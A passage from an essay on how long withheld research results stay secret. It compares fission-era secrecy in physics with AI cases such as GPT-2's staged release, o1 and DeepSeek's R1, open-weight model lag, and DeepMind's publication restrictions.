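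Physicists nearly agreed to withhold their fission results. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists asked their journal to delay their papers, and Szilard's friends cabled a plan to physicists in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not publish them yet. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

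Joliot's team replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work in February. This was partly a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen a different kind of neutron, emitted seconds after fission, which can't sustain a chain reaction. The French had other reasons too. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. The team needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and it expected copies of private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

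On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the French results may also have helped start the Soviet programme. Nobody can say how much later those programmes would have begun if Joliot had agreed, but very few people had the result, which was the first condition for a delay.

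### The graphite measurement

American physicists imposed secrecy on themselves in the summer of 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which held back the sensitive ones and showed them to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The scheme worked partly because a few editors controlled publication. Nobody could run such a scheme in AI, where researchers post papers and code online themselves.

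The time bought differed greatly between results. By February 1940 Szilard had finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and he asked the journal not to print it. But Weart lists scientists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union who reached much the same conclusion between June 1939 and that month. Weart names only one discoverer, Louis Turner of Princeton, for the route to plutonium, which led to one of the two bombs dropped on Japan. In late May Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold his paper. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

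The best-known withheld result concerns carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. German physicists later decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggested that publishing the figure might have changed the course of the war.

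*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the measurements in the German reports and casts doubt on that. The figures below are in millibarns, which here measure how readily a nucleus captures a neutron.

| Absorption by carbon | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, Germany, December 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi's secret measurement, April 1940 | 3.0 |
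| Walther Bothe's measurement, Germany, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Repeat of the American measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value | 3.2 |
| German estimate of the most a reactor could tolerate | 7.8 |

Fermi's secret figure for neutron absorption in graphite was the one Heisenberg had already predicted. Fermi probably got it through experimental error, since his graphite wasn't pure enough to give such a low value. If he had published it, Bothe might have suspected his own graphite sample sooner. But within a few months another German physicist found boron, a very strong neutron absorber, in the same kind of graphite. In its February 1942 review, the German army mentioned the boron but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

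Germany had lost access to the clean petroleum coke used to make the best graphite, and its steel industry was desperately short of any coke. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues conclude that the Germans made a reasonable choice. If so, keeping the secret gained little or no time against Germany. It may have gained some against others, since Weart notes that British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon.

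Anyone who wants to use a withheld result also needs everything else it depends on. Germany lacked the coke, so the number would have been of little use there. A hand-written learner would need a computer, and if Byrnes is right about the efficiency of such designs, an ordinary one might be enough. Once the algorithm became public, the learner's makers couldn't count on a shortage of materials to slow anyone down.

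### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. It cited concerns about "malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI withheld the trained weights, but its announcement explained that the model learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could try the same. By August, when OpenAI released a version about half the full size, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some of these groups also released their copies in stages. Withholding the weights had delayed groups like these by about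 six months or less.

Other developers also released larger models before the last release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company kept to its schedule anyway to give others an example of a complete staged release. It had found no attempts at malicious use. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the staged release pointless, while others welcomed it as a useful experiment.

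The delay seems to have been of some use against misuse, which was what OpenAI was worried about. A spammer who can't train a model gains nothing when a university trains one and doesn't release it, so the delay for that spammer lasted until somebody released a copy. But the same schedule would have barely slowed a rival company, which could have trained its own model on the first day.

### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

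In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, but not the details. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model called R1 and described its method.

The core of that method is short. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer $i$ a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

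$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. It trained R1 with a formula that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. If one of four answers is right, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it may have been close to a reasoning model by then. The four months are therefore a poor measure of how long a lab starting from scratch would have taken.

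*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. It also repeats a rumour, which its writer didn't find hard to believe, that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If so, OpenAI's real lead was the months it kept quiet plus the time others needed after the announcement, and outsiders can only see the second part.

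The essay compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one company has done something, others know it can be done and put much more effort into it. The same thing happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In seven months, before DeepMind published the full method, academics who knew only its general outline built a system that performed fairly close to it. On one measure of accuracy, their system scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90.

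In all these cases, many capable people wanted the result and could see that somebody had it. These cases suggest that once a company shows it has a sought-after method, it can expect to keep the method to itself for between a few weeks and most of a year.

### A lag between models and a lag between ideas

People sometimes estimate how fast ideas spread by measuring how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

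The four-month figure is uncertain even as a measure of the gap between models. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it. The figure also measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level is different and less certain.

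The time a company takes to match a competitor's scores can overstate or understate how long the competitor's ideas stayed secret. It would overstate it if the company understood the method on the day of release but needed three months to train a model with it, or lacked the computing power to do so. In 2025 two of the leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did on computing, according to Epoch AI.

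A company can also raise its models' scores without learning a competitor's method, by training on the competitor's answers. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's ability to smaller models by training them on only about four billion tokens of R1's output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way. In such cases the models' scores are close, but the follower may still not know how the leader trained its model.

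Both effects would differ for an understood design. If the algorithm could train in a couple of days, as in Mayer's Minecraft hypothetical, someone who learned the idea would have a working system almost immediately, rather than after months of training. A competitor who trained a neural network on the system's answers could copy some of its skills, but would not get a planner that anyone could read. A group that sold access to its system and kept the algorithm secret could therefore spread the capability without the part that was meant to make it safer.

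### What AI companies hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists, who couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now.

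The reported motive was commercial. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers complained that the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It is hard to think of a safety reason for withholding the work that made Google's models look weak. Six months is also about as long as a trade secret in this field seems to stay useful, judging by o1.

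OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reasons for withholding research. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's size, data or training method. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish work that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Unlike Conjecture's policy, these short statements of principle don't cover who decides or when a secret expires.

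A company with both motives has little reason to find out which one is keeping a result secret, and outsiders usually can't tell. But the difference matters a great deal for $T$. A company that guards a method for commercial reasons still uses it to build its own next model, so its rivals are delayed but the more capable system may arrive just as soon. The cutoff rule assumes that withholding delays dangerous AI, which is true only if the people who have the result don't exploit it either. Mayer's rule of ideally not running an algorithm he can't steer is a stronger commitment than any of these companies has made about its trade secrets.

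Commercial secrecy can also hide alignment research. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suggests that AI companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings that they can never publish, because doing so would reveal too much about how they train their models. He thinks this might explain why an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations contained so little detail. He is guessing and offers no evidence from inside a company. If he is right, alignment researchers elsewhere lose the most, since competitors can at least hire someone who knows the findings.

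Competitors do hire such people. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. If so, the embargo stopped results from getting out in papers but made them more likely to get out through departing staff. People who leave can't take the code with them, but they remember which ideas worked, which is often what a rival most wants to know.

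Szilard saw part of this problem in 1939, when he proposed paying young physicists extra because they gave up a chance to make a name for themselves by withholding a paper. A small group that asks its members to keep results private for years will need some way to address the same loss.

### Whether AI researchers will find it first

All these intervals come from a time when people did most of the research, and AI companies now report that this is changing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic claimed that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

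Both claims come from the companies themselves, which benefit when investors believe such numbers. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Help Net Security noted that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

A small independent test comes closer to measuring rediscovery. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that in mid-2026 an AI system could carry out experiments much more reliably than it could reach a conclusion an expert would accept.

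Reconstructing a secret from a hint seems to be easier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were, and the model worked out how to exploit them. A group that publishes a summary of its learner without the method should expect readers to have similar help in working out the method.

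An understood design may be unusually easy to find by automated search. Anyone can run a program to check whether it has learned a simple game, without an expert to judge the result. If each run takes an hour on an ordinary computer, a company with a thousand machines can test 24,000 variations a day. The search is much more likely to succeed if the algorithm needs only the right combination of known parts than if it needs a new concept.

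In the earlier example with a leak rate of 0.1, suppose AI makes every group five times as fast at finding the result. The delay with 20 groups drops from nearly six months to about five weeks, and the delay with two groups drops from more than three years to 11 months. But Epoch AI expects the companies with the most computing power to speed up most, because they can run more copies of the best models. Those companies also have the least reason, at present, to look beyond neural networks.

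### Ideas that few people are looking for

Most of the short delays in these cases occurred because many people were looking for the same result. After the discovery of fission, scientists in four countries worked out the prospects for a reactor within about eight months because they were all asking the same question. In 2024 every leading AI company wanted its models to reason better. Far fewer people work on hand-written algorithms for learning and planning, and many researchers believe that "The Bitter Lesson" has already ruled them out. A result in this area could therefore stay undiscovered for years, even if it is no harder to find than o1's method was.

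Szilard had a long head start on chain reactions because almost nobody else was interested in them for five years. Then the discovery of fission in Berlin made them an urgent subject in physics within weeks. Researchers would similarly turn to hand-written learners if progress on neural networks stalled, or if a system such as AXIOM succeeded at something people care about. A group that had expected to stay ahead for several years might then have only a few months left.

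The group also can't know how many competitors it has. Anyone estimating $n$ in 2019 would have had to guess whether to include MIRI's private research. The French physicists overestimated the number of their rivals. People who want to publish are more tempted to overestimate than to underestimate, because believing that someone else will find the result soon gives them a convenient reason to go ahead.

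Withholding a result also keeps it from alignment researchers outside the group. If nobody else would find it for three years, they go without it for that long, unless the group shows it to some of them privately. If every company is about to discover the method, those researchers would have it soon anyway.

A hint that the approach works could also shorten a long delay, even if no one had seen any of the code. If the hint raised the number of competitors from two to 20, the expected delay would fall from 40 months to less than six under the invented rates given at the beginning.
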